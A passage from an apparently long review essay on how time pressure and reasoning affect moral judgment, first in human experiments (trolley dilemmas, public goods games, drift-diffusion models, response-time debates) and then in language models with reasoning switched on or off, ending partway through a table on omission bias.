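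The players are also strangers, whereas we know most of the people who ask for our help. The social heuristics hypothesis implies that haste should matter little among friends and colleagues, since helping them usually benefits us in the long run. In the replication, the effect of time pressure on contributions was about 5 points lower among participants who knew someone else in the room than among those who knew nobody. This hints that acquaintance matters in some way, but it was one of 13 such comparisons, so it may be a coincidence. *A dual-process approach to cooperative decision-making under uncertainty* found that, in games with repeated rounds, time pressure raised cooperation only in the first few rounds.

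The rules of these games fit into a paragraph, so the games are easy to run in many countries and even with language models. But the experimenter spells out the options, as in trolley cases, so the games leave out situations where a hurried person doesn't notice that help is wanted, as a busy doctor might not notice that a colleague has too many patients.

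## Which options come to mind, and what response times show

Trolley cases and money games give people their options in advance. Smaldino and Richerson (2012) point out in *The Origins of Options* that most research on decisions does the same. But the doctor with ten patients has to think of her own options, and haste may affect that step differently from the weighing that follows.

### Acts that seem impossible in a hurry

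Suppose your car breaks down on the way to the airport. You might call a friend or hail a taxi. You could also hijack the next car, offer someone your own car in exchange for a ride, or try to levitate. Phillips and Cushman (2017), in *Morality Constrains the Default Representation of What Is Possible*, gave people stories like this and asked them which of 144 such acts were possible. Half the participants had to answer within 1.5 seconds, and the others had time to reflect.

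According to the Harvard Gazette's *Me, steal?* (2017), people called a quarter of the immoral acts impossible when they had time to reflect, and as many as half when they were hurried. Watkins and Brandt (2019) replicated the effect in *The moral landscape of war*. *By default, people treat immoral actions as impossible*, Phillips's summary in TheScienceBreaker, reports that haste made no real difference to judgments of ordinary acts such as taking a taxi. Random guessing therefore cannot explain the effect, because it would have made people call ordinary acts impossible more often too.

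Phillips and Cushman conclude that people leave immoral acts out by default and need time to correct this. Cushman suggests that the default helps people behave well, since an option can become tempting once someone admits it is possible. But "you can't do that" often means only that you shouldn't, and some hurried participants may have understood the question that way. The experimenters also named each act, so their results do not show which would have come to mind unprompted.

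If people do leave immoral acts out of their search, trolley experiments would not detect it. In the footbridge case, the experimenter suggests pushing the man, which a hurried bystander on a real bridge might never think of. Haste could then make people follow the rule against harming more often in real life, even if it had no such effect in the experiments.

### How habit narrows the search

In *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value*, Morris, Phillips and colleagues distinguish two ways of valuing an action. Its cached value is a stored average of how well it has turned out in the past, which takes almost no effort to recall. Its context-specific value is how good it would be now, which people have to work out. They propose that people use cached value to come up with a few options, then choose among them by context-specific value.

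A simulation shows how much work this saves. An agent has 1,000 possible actions and 1,025 units of time. Evaluating an action's current value takes 1 unit, and performing an action takes 25. An agent that evaluates all 1,000 actions has time to perform the best one only once. An agent that relies on cached values alone can act 41 times, but often chooses badly. An agent that evaluates the five actions with the best cached values before each choice can act 34 times and chooses better. When past results were an imperfect guide to the present, agents did best by considering between 2 and 12 actions. Considering every action was nearly as good only when there were few of them and each took a long time to perform.

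The experiments suggest that people do something similar. In one, 185 people imagined that they had just had dental surgery and had to avoid food that was moist, chewy or full of seeds. They chose a dinner and then listed every dish that had come to mind. They generally liked 66 per cent of these dishes more than average, and 13 per cent less. Only 49 per cent were better than average for someone with those restrictions, and 33 per cent were worse. But 85 per cent of the dishes they chose were better than average for the situation. So general liking strongly influenced which dishes people thought of, even though they mostly chose one that suited the situation.

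People found it hard to search in any other way. Morris and colleagues asked some participants for the meal they would least want and others for the best meal. Those asked for the least wanted meal were over six times as likely to think of food they liked as those asked for the best meal were to think of food they disliked.

These experiments relied on people's memory of what they had considered, and none was about morality. Phillips, Morris and Cushman (2019) extended the idea to moral judgment in *How we know what not to think*. They reviewed research across the cognitive sciences and found that the actions people consider by default are likely and generally valuable.

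This kind of search misses actions that are usually bad but would be good now. Suppose the doctor once woke the surgeon asleep upstairs for something minor and was reprimanded. She may not think of waking the surgeon on the night when it would save two patients. People who have learned that lying usually turns out badly may not think of a lie that would save a life. More time will help the doctor only if she spends some of it looking for other options instead of comparing the patients. Participants in a pilot study by Morris and colleagues reported considering more options when they had more time, so haste probably shortens the list.

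### A running total with two boundaries

Once two options have come to mind, people still have to weigh them. Many psychologists model this as evidence accumulation. Someone deciding whether to push the man off the footbridge keeps a running total that starts at zero. Reasons for pushing raise it and reasons for refusing lower it, but noise makes it move unevenly. The person pushes if the total reaches an upper boundary and refuses if it reaches a lower one.

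The average speed at which the total rises is called the drift, v, and the distance between the boundaries is a. If the total starts halfway between the boundaries and the noise has a standard size of one unit, the probability of the consequentialist choice is

1/(1 + exp(−va)).

People in a hurry decide on less evidence, so their boundaries are closer together. The table shows the effect in two dilemmas when haste reduces a from 2 to 1.

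| Dilemma | Drift | Consequentialist choices without haste (a = 2) | With haste (a = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most people favour saving more lives | 0.5 | 73% | 62% |
| Most people favour keeping to the rule | −0.5 | 27% | 38% |

When people hurry, the average decision takes about a quarter as long and noise influences it more, so the percentages choosing each option move towards 50, as they do when people guess. One process can therefore explain why haste has opposite effects in different dilemmas.

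This simple version does not fit every result. In the experiment by Tinghög and colleagues, hurried people made more consequentialist choices in both the switch and footbridge cases. The model can produce this pattern if people start with a bias towards acting. If the running total starts at 0.3 instead of zero, haste raises the share of consequentialist choices from 84 to 87 per cent in the first dilemma and from 42 to 71 per cent in the second. But a model that can fit so many patterns explains little until researchers also test it against other data, such as response times.

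### Generosity by mistake

Hutcherson, Bushong and Rangel (2015), in *A Neurocomputational Model of Altruistic Choice and Its Implications*, tested the model against choices and response times. Each of 51 men made 180 decisions. In each decision, he could take $50 for himself and $50 for a stranger, or accept a proposal that gave one of them more and the other less. The men chose generously 21 per cent of the time. Their generous choices took 2.30 seconds on average and their selfish ones 2.13, which might suggest that selfishness is intuitive and generosity takes self-control.

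Hutcherson and colleagues reproduced this difference with a single process. In their model, the drift is

w<sub>self</sub> × (own amount − $50) + w<sub>other</sub> × (stranger's amount − $50).

The average weights were 0.006 for the man's own money and 0.001 for the stranger's. With these weights, losing $10 so that the stranger gains $50 gives a drift of −0.06 + 0.05 = −0.01. This drift is toward refusing, but it is so weak that noise will often lead the man to accept, usually after a long time.

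For someone who cares more about his own money, most mistakes are therefore generous. By the model's estimate, 49 per cent of the generous choices were mistakes, compared with 10 per cent of the selfish ones. Men with lower boundaries also gave more. So if haste lowers the boundaries, it could make people more generous even if they have no intuition to be generous, at least where most people prefer to keep the money.

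The researchers checked this with brain scans. The computer reversed 40 per cent of the men's choices at random. A brain region that responds to rewards was more active when the computer reversed a generous choice than when it reversed a selfish one. Hutcherson and colleagues suggest that the men felt relieved. But a "mistake" here means only a choice that goes against a man's average weights. If his concern for the stranger varied from one decision to the next, some of the choices counted as mistakes may have been sincere. The experiment also did not vary time pressure, so the effect of haste is a prediction from the model.

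### Why a fast answer need not be intuitive

*Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference* (Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues, 2015) describes a hypothetical experimenter who wants to know whether people intuitively prefer ale or bourbon. She offers excellent ales and cheap bourbons, finds that people choose ale faster, and concludes that ale is the intuitive choice. A colleague who offers cheap ales and excellent bourbons finds the opposite. The paper uses the example to show that people choose quickly when one option is clearly better to them, whatever kind of thinking they use.

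Krajbich and colleagues then reversed a well-known result in the same way. Rand, Greene and Nowak had found that people who decided faster in the public goods game contributed more. Krajbich and colleagues had 175 people play the game three times, and changed how much each player received for every unit anyone contributed.

| Return to each player per unit | Average contribution | Faster half of players | Slower half |
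|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 25% | 14% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 43% | 53% |
| 0.9 | 63% | 70% | 58% |

Faster players were more selfish when contributing did little good, and more generous when it did a lot of good and cost almost nothing. (The difference in the middle row could be due to chance.) An experimenter can therefore make either selfishness or generosity look intuitive by choosing the return on contributing. Krajbich and colleagues add that people may still have a general bias towards cooperating, and that their argument does not apply to experiments that impose deadlines.

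### Response times in moral dilemmas

The dual-process model drew early support from response times. In 2001 Greene and colleagues found that people took especially long to approve of acts like pushing the man, as the model predicts. In 2009 McGuire and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that this result came from a few dilemmas in which almost everyone had rejected the proposed act. The pattern disappeared when those dilemmas were excluded.

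Approval can take longer than refusal on average across a set of dilemmas even when it is no slower in any one of them. In a hypothetical example, 95 of 100 people refuse in one dilemma, and both answers take 6 seconds on average. In a second dilemma, 50 refuse and 50 approve, and both answers take 10 seconds on average. Across the two dilemmas, the average refusal takes (95 × 6 + 50 × 10)/145 = 7.4 seconds and the average approval takes (5 × 6 + 50 × 10)/55 = 9.6 seconds.

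Other response times fit the dual-process model poorly. Cummins and Cummins (2012), in *Emotion and Deliberative Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, found that limiting people's time made them less consequentialist, as the model predicts. But people answered faster when the proposed act broke more deontological rules. The model predicts slower answers in these cases because there should be more conflict. In a study by Moore and colleagues, the slowest answers were refusals in dilemmas without personal force, like the switch case.

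The rarer of two answers tends to be slower for that reason alone. In a 2017 meta-analysis, Jonathan Baron and Burcu Gürçay therefore estimated how long each answer takes when a person is equally likely to give either one. If consequentialist answers often come from correcting a first impulse, they should be slower even then, but Baron and Gürçay found no such difference. They think both answers are usually available from the start and that people compare the reasons for them.

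### Do the tests assume what they set out to prove?

Quinlan and Cohen argue that many tests of the dual-process model are circular. Researchers label pushing the man "utilitarian" and refusing "deontological", then treat each answer as evidence of the matching kind of reasoning. This is justified only if people use no other kind of reasoning, each kind always leads to the same answer, and nobody makes mistakes. If half the participants push the man, perhaps half reasoned about consequences and half about rules. But they may all have guessed, or they may all have tried to do the most good and got it wrong half the time.

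If a researcher then finds that the answers labelled "utilitarian" are slower, she has learned something about people who push the man, but she has not shown that reasoning about consequences is slow. The labels are also doubtful for many dilemmas. Kahane and Shackel showed a widely used set to five professional philosophers and found that fewer than half of the dilemmas involved a choice between a utilitarian and a deontological option.

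Quinlan and Cohen also object that the model does not specify how the two processes compete. Suppose the emotional process takes 2 seconds and the calculation takes 5. If people act on whichever finishes first, they will always refuse after 2 seconds. If they wait for both, refusals will take at least 5 seconds too. Neither version predicts quick refusals and slow approvals. The model would predict those times if people started with the emotional response and sometimes corrected it, but Bago and De Neys found that most people who ended with the consequentialist answer had started with it.

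The best defence of the dual-process model is that some tests of it work even if some answers are mislabelled. Suppose 50 of 100 people with plenty of time push the man, 35 because they compared the numbers and 15 for other reasons. If a deadline stops a third of the 35 from making the comparison, and they refuse instead, only about 38 people will push. The model's prediction that a deadline reduces "utilitarian" answers would then be correct, even though 30 per cent of the "utilitarian" answers given without a deadline did not come from utilitarian reasoning. Experimenters assign deadlines at random, so they can test this prediction without knowing how any particular person reasoned.

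The model's predictions about deadlines can be proved wrong, and the deadline studies have mostly contradicted them. Quinlan and Cohen's objection that the model is unfalsifiable is stronger against researchers who explain away these failures. Such researchers can say that a dilemma did not provoke enough emotion, because the model doesn't specify in advance which dilemmas will. For a fair test, they would have to measure people's emotional responses to each dilemma before setting any deadlines.

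Defenders of dual-process theory can also deny that speed is essential to it. In *Rethinking fast and slow*, a reply to Krajbich and colleagues, Pennycook, Fugelsang and colleagues (2016) describe one type of thinking as starting automatically and the other as deliberate and dependent on working memory. On this definition, deliberate thinking could sometimes be quick. But then Krajbich and colleagues were right that a quick answer is not evidence of intuition.

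Quinlan and Cohen prefer psychological value theory, an accumulation model that Cohen helped to develop, in which people try to save whichever group they value more and choose slowly when they value the two almost equally. They report that the theory accounts for over 90 per cent of the variation in choices and times across its experiments. According to the theory, people rarely push the man because they are biased towards doing nothing. Greene's defenders could reply that this bias is the emotional response under another name, and a good fit to the data would not show which description is right.

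### What response times can identify

Response times are most useful when the same person makes many similar decisions. In the simplest accumulation model, the proportion of consequentialist answers a person gives to a dilemma is the same whether they answer quickly or slowly. With a drift of 0.5 and boundaries 2 units apart, that proportion is 73 per cent. If someone's quick answers were mostly refusals and their slow ones mostly approvals, that model would be wrong.

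Two processes could produce this pattern if an emotional response pushed the total down at first and a calculation later pushed it up. A single process that starts closer to refusal could also produce it, because the total can reach the nearer boundary quickly by chance. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to collect many answers from each person and look at the whole spread of times instead of the averages. Hutcherson and colleagues showed that this is practical with divisions of money, but someone who judges the footbridge case 180 times will soon start repeating the same answer.

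Response times can also suggest how close a choice was. If the doctor takes a long time to choose between two patients, she probably finds their claims about equally strong. If she decides at once, she may find one claim much stronger, or she may be applying a rule she thought about carefully years ago. Her speed in choosing between the two patients does not show whether she ever thought of waking the surgeon.

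## Moral verdicts of language models with reasoning on and off

A person can judge the footbridge case for the first time only once. Bago and De Neys had to ask for a hurried answer first, and their participants could remember it when they answered again with more time. A language model has no memory of an earlier request unless the user includes it in the new one, so an experimenter can give the same model the same case repeatedly. Many models also have a setting that turns their reasoning on or off. If the experimenter changes only that setting, any difference in the answers beyond the usual variation between runs must come from it.

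Comparing a model's verdicts with reasoning on and off avoids several problems of the deadline experiments. The model receives the whole case in both conditions, and no answers have to be excluded for being late. The experimenter can also count the reasoning tokens to see whether the model reasoned at all.

### The same model in both settings

In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave 100 cases to five models with reasoning off and on. The cases included 15 trolley problems and ten current controversies, such as gene editing and autonomous weapons. Each model judged each case three times in each setting, and Madur compared the majority verdicts. The models also chose one of six labels, such as "utilitarian" or "deontological", for the ethical framework behind their answer.

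| Model | Average reasoning tokens when on | Verdict changed | Framework label changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1% | 9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2,639 | 9% | 15% |

At most 9 per cent of each model's verdicts therefore changed when reasoning was turned on, and chance may account for some of the changes. When a model judged the same case three times in the same setting, its verdicts differed on 0 to 7 of the 100 cases, depending on the model and the setting. A model that in effect tossed a coin on nine cases would give mixed verdicts on about seven of them, because three tosses give a mixed result three times out of four. Its majority verdicts with reasoning off and on would then differ on four or five of the nine, even if reasoning had no effect. For a model that inconsistent,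 chance could explain about half of a 9 per cent change.

Madur concludes that reasoning changes a model's stated rationale more often than its verdict. But models chose their rationale from six labels and their verdict from two options, so the rationale had more ways to change. The labels also varied more than the verdicts between identical runs, on 4 to 22 cases, and they may not reflect how the models reasoned. Madur searched the reasoning for terms typical of each ethical framework, such as "categorical imperative". In three models, the framework with the most such terms matched the label at least 90 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 24 per cent for Claude. However, only 25 of Claude's 286 reasoning texts contained any of these terms, and Anthropic and OpenAI release summaries instead of the full reasoning.

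With reasoning off, all five models agreed on 79 cases. On the other 21, which included footbridge cases and the torture of a suspect to find a bomb, an average of 5.4 of the ten possible pairs of models agreed. (If four models agree and one disagrees, six pairs agree.) With reasoning on, the average rose to 6.7. Agreement rose on ten of these cases and fell on four. A test of this difference gave p = 0.026, but Madur made about 20 comparisons, and the result would not be statistically significant after correcting for that.

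The way Madur selected the disputed cases is another reason for doubt. If chance caused some of the disagreement on those 21 cases, that disagreement would probably have shrunk in a second run with reasoning still off. On the 79 unanimous cases, agreement could only fall, and on four of them one model disagreed with the rest when reasoning was on. Across all the cases, agreement barely changed, going from 0.78 to 0.79 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Repeating the whole test with reasoning off would show how much of the narrowing was due to reasoning.

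Madur also tested consistency with ten sets of three cases that differed only in a detail such as someone's race or nationality. The number of sets in which DeepSeek's verdicts differed fell from three with reasoning off to one with reasoning on. For GPT-5.5 and Qwen it fell from two to one, and for Claude and Gemini it stayed at one. But on ten pairs of cases that differed only in wording, Claude and DeepSeek each went from no inconsistent pairs to one. Most of these changes involve a single set or pair, so they are weak evidence in either direction.

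### What "on" and "off" mean

With reasoning on, Claude used an average of 33 reasoning tokens, enough for a sentence or two, while Qwen used 80 times as many. A small effect of reasoning on Claude's verdicts may therefore mean only that it hardly reasoned. The two models that reasoned longest changed the most verdicts, but they also differ from the others in many other ways.

What counts as "off" also varies. Google's lowest setting for Gemini 3 Flash still allows a little reasoning, so Madur compared minimal with low reasoning in that model. Madur's prompt asked for the verdict first and a short justification afterwards, so a model with reasoning off gave its verdict before writing any argument. If the prompt had asked for the argument first, the model would have reasoned in its visible answer, even with reasoning off.

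When a model decides whether to reason, turning reasoning on only allows it to do so. An experimenter who does not check the token counts could compare two sets of answers that were both produced without reasoning.

### The "utilitarian turn"

If the dual-process model applied to machines, reasoning would make their answers more consequentialist. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, found an apparent shift in this direction. They asked two OpenAI models 1,000 times each whether to pull the lever in the switch case and whether to push the man in the footbridge case. GPT-4o, which does not reason before it answers, recommended pulling the lever in 41.5 per cent of its answers and never recommended pushing the man. The reasoning model o1-mini recommended pulling the lever in 99.2 per cent and pushing the man in 40.1 per cent.

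These are two different models, so they differ in more than reasoning. o1-mini may also be unusual among reasoning models. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (Ahmad and Takemoto, 2025) found that o1-mini almost always spared the larger group in dilemmas about self-driving cars, whereas o1, the full-sized reasoning model, answered much like GPT-4o.

In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) repeated the experiment and varied the wording. OpenAI had retired o1-mini by then, so Himmelreich tested the reasoning models o3-mini and o3, along with GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini. The original prompt named the trolley problem without describing it, included the question "Should I pull the lever?" and required a yes or no answer. One new version described the situation in full. In another, the question was whether pulling the lever was morally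 permissible. The table shows the percentage of answers in favour of pulling or pushing, based on 100 answers per wording.

| Model | Switch: original | Switch: described | Switch: permissible? | Footbridge: original | Footbridge: described | Footbridge: permissible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 | 100 | 99 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 100 | 100 | 7 | 0 | 92 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 2 | 71 | 53 |
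| o3 (reasoning) | 86 | 94 | 97 | 5 | 43 | 9 |

In the switch case, GPT-4o differed from the reasoning models only when the prompt used the original wording. Himmelreich attributes its low score to refusals, which the request for advice seems to have triggered. In 69 of 100 answers, GPT-4o declined to answer or discussed the dilemma without choosing. But the wording must also have changed the clear answers, because 14 of them were in favour and 17 against, while the new wordings produced almost nothing but approval.

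The footbridge results give the claim more support. When the prompt described the case, o3-mini chose to push in 71 per cent of answers and o3 in 43 per cent, while the other models never did. o3 refused to answer another 30 per cent of the time, so it favoured pushing in about 61 per cent of its clear answers. The original wording hid this difference because o3-mini refused 86 times in 100 and o3 refused 55 times.

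But when the question was whether pushing is permissible, o3 approved in only 9 per cent of answers, while GPT-4o-mini, which does not reason, approved in 92 per cent. GPT-4o-mini's answers are hard to interpret because it also answered "yes" 91 per cent of the time in a version of the switch case where "yes" meant leaving the lever alone, although it normally favours pulling. With GPT-4o-mini excluded, the two reasoning models endorsed pushing more often than GPT-4o did, by 2 to 71 percentage points depending on the wording. All four models date from 2024 or early 2025, and OpenAI has replaced them several times since.

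Himmelreich also found by accident that answers can change over time. With the same prompt and the same version of GPT-4o, the share of answers in favour of pulling the lever was 30 per cent on 5 March 2026 and 14 per cent nine days later. The share was stable within each session. Himmelreich suspects that OpenAI had changed its safety filters or other software around the model. If an experimenter tested a model with reasoning off one week and on the next, they could mistake such a change for an effect of reasoning. Alternating between the two settings within one session would avoid this.

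### Reasons before and after the answer

*Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) used many more cases, 640 dilemmas in which a self-driving car with failed brakes had to spare one of two groups. The researchers told standard models either to reason step by step and then decide, or to decide and then explain. A second language model sorted the stated reasons into 16 types, eight consequentialist and eight deontological.

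When the groups differed in size, models spared the larger group about 64 per cent of the time if they decided first and about 79 per cent if they reasoned first. The choices of models that reasoned first look more utilitarian, but a smaller share of their reasons was consequentialist, 53 per cent compared with about 62 per cent for models that decided first.

This is partly because Samway and colleagues classify the idea that all lives have equal value as deontological, and models that often appealed to it tended to spare the larger group. In these dilemmas, the car kills someone whichever way it goes, and neither choice requires using a person as a means. A rule of treating every life equally can therefore favour the same choice as a count of lives, so sparing more people does not show that a model has stopped using rules.

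Samway and colleagues suggest that models that decide first rely on associations from their training, such as one between doctors and social worth. The difference would also arise if models answered more randomly when they decided first. For example, models that spare the larger group 79 per cent of the time when they reason first would spare it about 64 per cent of the time if they chose at random in half the cases when they decided first.

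The study also paired six reasoning models with similar standard ones. Every reasoning model spared the larger group more often than its standard counterpart, but in four of the pairs the two models had been trained differently. The other two pairs compared versions of Qwen 3 with reasoning off and on. Turning reasoning on raised the share of decisions that spared the larger group only from 92 to 94 per cent in one pair and from 95 to 100 per cent in the other. The models with reasoning off had still been told to think step by step, so this comparison does not show how a model answers without any reasoning.

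### Closer to people, or further away?

In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2026) compared models' choices with those people made in the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected 40 million decisions about whom a self-driving car should spare. Takemoto calculated how strongly each of nine factors, such as age, the number of people, and whether they were crossing legally, influenced the choice. He then measured how far each model was from people's average preferences by the distance between its nine numbers and the human ones.

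Across 75 model configurations, larger models were closer to people, and a tenfold increase in size cut the distance by about 21 per cent. Reasoning models were also closer than standard ones of the same size, but mostly among small models. In Takemoto's fitted equation, reasoning multiplies the distance by

10<sup>−0.156 + 0.057 log<sub>10</sub> S</sup>,

where S is the model's size in billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. At 8 billion parameters, reasoning reduces the distance by about 21 per cent, and at 70 billion by about 11 per cent. The benefit disappears at around 550 billion. These figures are rough, because many of the comparisons are between different models and the sizes of commercial models are estimates. Nearly all the models came out in 2024 or 2025.

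Reasoning could also produce this pattern by reducing random answers. If a model shares people's preferences but answers half the cases at random, all nine of its numbers are halved, which puts it far from people. A small model probably gives more random answers, so it has more to gain from reasoning, which could bring its numbers closer to people's without changing what it favours.

*Assessing Behavioral Effects of Reasoning (or the lack of) in LLMs* (2025) reports the opposite result for other kinds of cases. It compares quick and reasoned answers to taboo dilemmas, trolley problems and conflicts between principles for AI systems. Models that did not reason were closer to human intuitions, while those that did tended to favour consequentialist or rule-based choices and sometimes overrode people's autonomy or privacy. If reasoning can push models towards either kind of choice, a test that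 measures only whether they become more utilitarian will miss part of its effect.

Reasoning can bring a model's answers closer to people's on one question and move them further away on another in the same case. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) asked models to choose which of two patients would get a kidney. The patients are alike except that Patient B used to smoke, drink heavily or take drugs. In a related set of cases, the models rated B's responsibility on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers tested seven models with reasoning off and on, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, all from April 2026.

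With reasoning on, the models' ratings of B's responsibility rose by an average of 0.36 points for the illness and 0.56 points for not getting the kidney, which brought them closer to people's ratings. Claude Opus 4.7's ratings hardly changed, but it could skip the reasoning and may often have done so.

About 68 per cent of people gave the kidney to Patient A. The models instead chose to decide at random in 81.5 per cent of answers with reasoning off and 88.0 per cent with it on. Two models account for most of this rise. DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose Patient A in 33 per cent of its answers without reasoning and 2 per cent with it, and GPT-5.4-mini went from 59 to 46 per cent. The other five almost never chose Patient A in either setting, so they had few such answers for reasoning to change.

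The doctor in the story expects both patients to do equally well with the kidney, so someone who cares only about outcomes would have no reason to prefer either. These results are therefore not evidence about whether reasoning makes models more utilitarian. The format of the questions affected the answers more than reasoning did. When Hosseini and colleagues asked each question in a separate conversation, the share of random allocations across all their models fell from 83 to 64 per cent.

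Hosseini and colleagues think the models acted on a principle of equal treatment, and they examined the models' stated reasons to check. In 279 answers, a model rated B highly responsible but still chose at random. In 97 per cent of these, it acknowledged B's responsibility and then appealed to fairness, so the models probably had not overlooked B's past. But the researchers identified the reasons mostly by keywords, and almost any defence of a random draw will mention fairness.

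### Copies that discuss the case

Another way to use more computation is to let several copies of a model discuss a case. Unlike in parallel scaling, each copy reads what the others have written and can revise its answer. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) tested six models, each working alone and in groups of two or three copies. The groups discussed each dilemma for six rounds and tried to agree. The models rated how acceptable the proposed act was, from 1 to 7.

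In dilemmas like the footbridge case, where the agent harms someone directly, models rated the act as more acceptable after discussing it in groups than when working alone. The odds of a rating above any given point on the scale rose by about 80 per cent. A model that gave a rating of 5 or more half the time when alone would do so about 64 per cent of the time in a group. All six models shifted in this direction, though GPT-4.1's shift was clear only in groups of three. In dilemmas like the switch case, discussion made no significant difference.

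Two of the six were reasoning models, and they also shifted, so discussion seems to add something to what a model does by reasoning alone. But the groups also produced far more text than the single models and had instructions to seek agreement. To separate these influences, one could have a single copy write as much as a group, or have a group discuss the case without trying to agree.

Human groups also accept more harm for the greater good than individuals do, and a recent study that Keshmirian and colleagues cite attributes this to greater sensitivity to consequences. Keshmirian and colleagues are less clear about why the models changed. They report that groups of models became more impartial between people, and they also measured willingness to harm someone for a good end. For every model, one of these measures rose and the other fell, although some of the changes were small enough to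 be due to chance. The models may therefore have reached similar ratings for different reasons.

### Grading the reasoning itself

Some datasets label each case, so researchers can count how many of a model's verdicts match the labels. *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) used four such datasets and found that asking for reasoning before the verdict raised the scores of all 12 models tested. Many dilemmas have more than one defensible answer, so *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee, Calcott and colleagues, 2025) grades the reasoning instead of the verdict.

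The benchmark contains 1,000 moral scenarios and more than 23,000 criteria for scoring a model's reasoning about them. The criteria describe what experts think good reasoning should include or avoid, such as identifying who might be harmed, weighing the trade-offs and ending with practical advice. Two models can therefore reach opposite verdicts and both score well, and a model can score badly even if most people would accept its verdict. Another 150 examples test whether a model can reason within each of five major ethical theories.

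Chiu and colleagues found that neither a model's size nor its results in mathematics, programming and science predicted how well it did. Models also favoured some moral theories over others, including act-utilitarianism and Kant's ethics, possibly as a side effect of how developers train them. If so, a model that reasons for longer may set out the theory it already favours in more detail.

A score of this kind depends on who wrote the criteria and how. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) warns that vague wording and gaps in the criteria can produce score differences unrelated to a model's ability to spot what matters morally. A model can be penalised for raising a good point that the experts left out. Length may also distort the scores, since a model that writes more has more chances to meet each criterion.

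A model's written reasoning may also have had little influence on its verdict, even when the reasoning was good. Samway and colleagues compared the reasons each model tended to give with how often it spared the larger group. The two were more strongly related when models gave their reasons before deciding than when they gave them afterwards. This correlation across models does not prove that the earlier reasons caused the decisions. A direct test would be to delete or change one of the reasons before the model answers and see whether the verdict changes.

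## When more reasoning by language models helps and when it harms

Turning reasoning on changed at most 9 per cent of each model's verdicts in Madur's experiment, but the experiment could not show whether the new verdicts were better. In mathematics, researchers can check a changed answer against an answer key. *When More Thinking Hurts* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that had the right answer to a counting problem, 220, after 4,000 tokens of reasoning. The model then checked whether it had counted some cases twice, and by 8,000 tokens it had changed its answer to 198.

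This is overthinking, because the extra reasoning made the answer worse by a clear standard. It is harder to say how often this happens. Zhou and colleagues report that accuracy on 60 competition problems peaked at 12,000 tokens and then fell, but their figures are inconsistent. Between 12,000 and 16,000 tokens, they count 79 changes from right to wrong and 24 from wrong to right. That is a net loss of 55 correct answers on 60 problems, yet accuracy fell only from 55.8 to 54.9 per cent.

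Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) give better evidence in *Thinking Past the Answer*. They tested five models on questions about images, cutting each model's reasoning at every line break and making it answer there. They call reasoning past the first correct answer "verbose" overthinking if the model keeps that answer, and "harmful" overthinking if the model loses it. On a set of mathematical questions with pictures, the model VL-Rethinker was right 73 per cent of the time, but would have been right 85 per cent of the time if it had always stopped at its first correct answer.

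Some of these lost answers were probably lucky guesses. A model that guessed at random among four options at five points would pick the right one at least once 76 per cent of the time. But harmful overthinking was more common on open-ended questions (24 per cent) than on multiple-choice ones (11 per cent), and lucky guesses are much rarer without a list of options. So the models seem to have lost some answers they had worked out.

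Suppose a model rejects pushing the man off the footbridge after 4,000 tokens of reasoning but approves of it after 8,000. A consequentialist would say the extra reasoning helped, while a deontologist would call it overthinking. We need a standard to judge whether it helped, and researchers have used three: consistency, fit with the model's own judgment, and results for others.

### Consistency

In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) tested whether more reasoning makes models less sensitive to details that should not matter. The study used 30 managerial decisions, each in two versions, and 12,350 calls to seven models. Five of the decisions tested anchoring, the tendency to make estimates too close to a number one has just seen. The rest tested five other biases, such as reacting differently to the same facts when the text presents them as gains rather than losses.

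Kraishan measured bias as the shift in the average answer between the two versions, divided by the length of the answer scale. If an irrelevant number moves the average answer from 5 to 6.6 on a scale from 0 to 10, the score is 0.16, which was about the average score for anchoring. Reasoning models were no less biased than similar models without reasoning, and no model's bias reliably fell as it used more reasoning tokens.

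The study provides less evidence about very long reasoning, because the length of the models' reasoning often did not follow the limits Kraishan set. With limits of 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens, Claude Haiku 4.5 used an average of 437, 575 and 620 tokens. GPT-5.1 used about 117 under all three limits, and DeepSeek-R1 went over the lowest limit in 79 per cent of its answers.

A one-line instruction to restate every number in the prompt before answering lowered anchoring on all five decisions where it was tested. With only five decisions, this could be chance (p = .057), and the average reduction was about a tenth of the anchoring effect. The decisions were managerial, not moral, so these results give a reason to doubt that longer reasoning makes moral judgments more consistent, but they don't test it directly.

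*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) did use moral cases. In one, a driver has hit a deer, which is lying in pain on the road. In the first version, a friend will kill the deer if the driver asks. In the second, the friend is about to kill it and will stop only if the driver objects. A driver who wants to end the deer's suffering should say yes when the question is whether to ask the friend, and no when it is whether to object. A driver who says no both times lets the deer live in the first version and die in the second. Lee and colleagues call this omission bias, a preference for doing nothing whatever the outcome. Saying yes both times is action bias.

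They gave 218 pairs of this kind to eight models, with five different instructions. The table shows the average results.

| Instruction | No both times (omission bias) | Yes both times (action bias) | Same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 30% | 6% | 64% |
| Think step by step | 14% | 14% | 72% |
| State a moral principle, then apply it | 21% | 11% | 68% |
| Give a tentative answer, then argue against it | 40% | 5% | 54% |
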